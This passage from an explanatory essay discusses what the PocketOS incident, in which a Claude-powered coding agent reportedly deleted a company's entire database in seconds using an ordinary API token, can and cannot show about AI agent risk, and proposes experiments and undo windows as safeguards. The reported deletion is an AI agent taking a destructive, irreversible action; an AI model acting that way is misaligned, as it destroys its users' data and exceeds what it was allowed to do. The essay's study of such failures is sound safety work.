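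The PocketOS incident is better documented because the customer and the provider both described it publicly and agree on the central facts. It shows that hidden state and a destructive action can occur together in ordinary work. This evidence is useful because the recovery experiments used artificial files and most agent benchmarks can be reset. The incident is a poorer example of delayed feedback because the damage was discovered quickly.

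No collection of such cases shows how often they happen. The AI Incident Database's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) lists a news report on PocketOS under Incident 1469. The number of entries in the database depends on what people notice and submit. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, while a company that quietly restores a backup may never tell anyone. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many agents had similar access and caused no harm, since ten deletions would be alarming in a thousand working sessions but not in a billion.

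Railway deletions can now be undone for 48 hours, so the company could roughly estimate the rate of mistaken deletions by counting how often users cancel them. It could also compare deletions by agents with those by people, but the two would be hard to tell apart because the PocketOS agent used the same kind of token as an ordinary script.

The incident also can't show what would have happened with a different model, clearer instructions or a human developer. A tired developer with the same token might have made the same mistake. Researchers could test this by building a copy of PocketOS's set-up with a simulated provider, then giving many agents and developers the same credential problem. Changing one safeguard at a time would show how often each one prevents the deletion.

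Most of these cases involved coding agents, which can send commands directly to a server, so the cases may be a poor guide to browser agents. On Railway's website, a browser agent would have had to confirm the deletion, and PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it. An airline's website may offer no such protection, since clicking "pay" for a non-refundable fare can take effect immediately.
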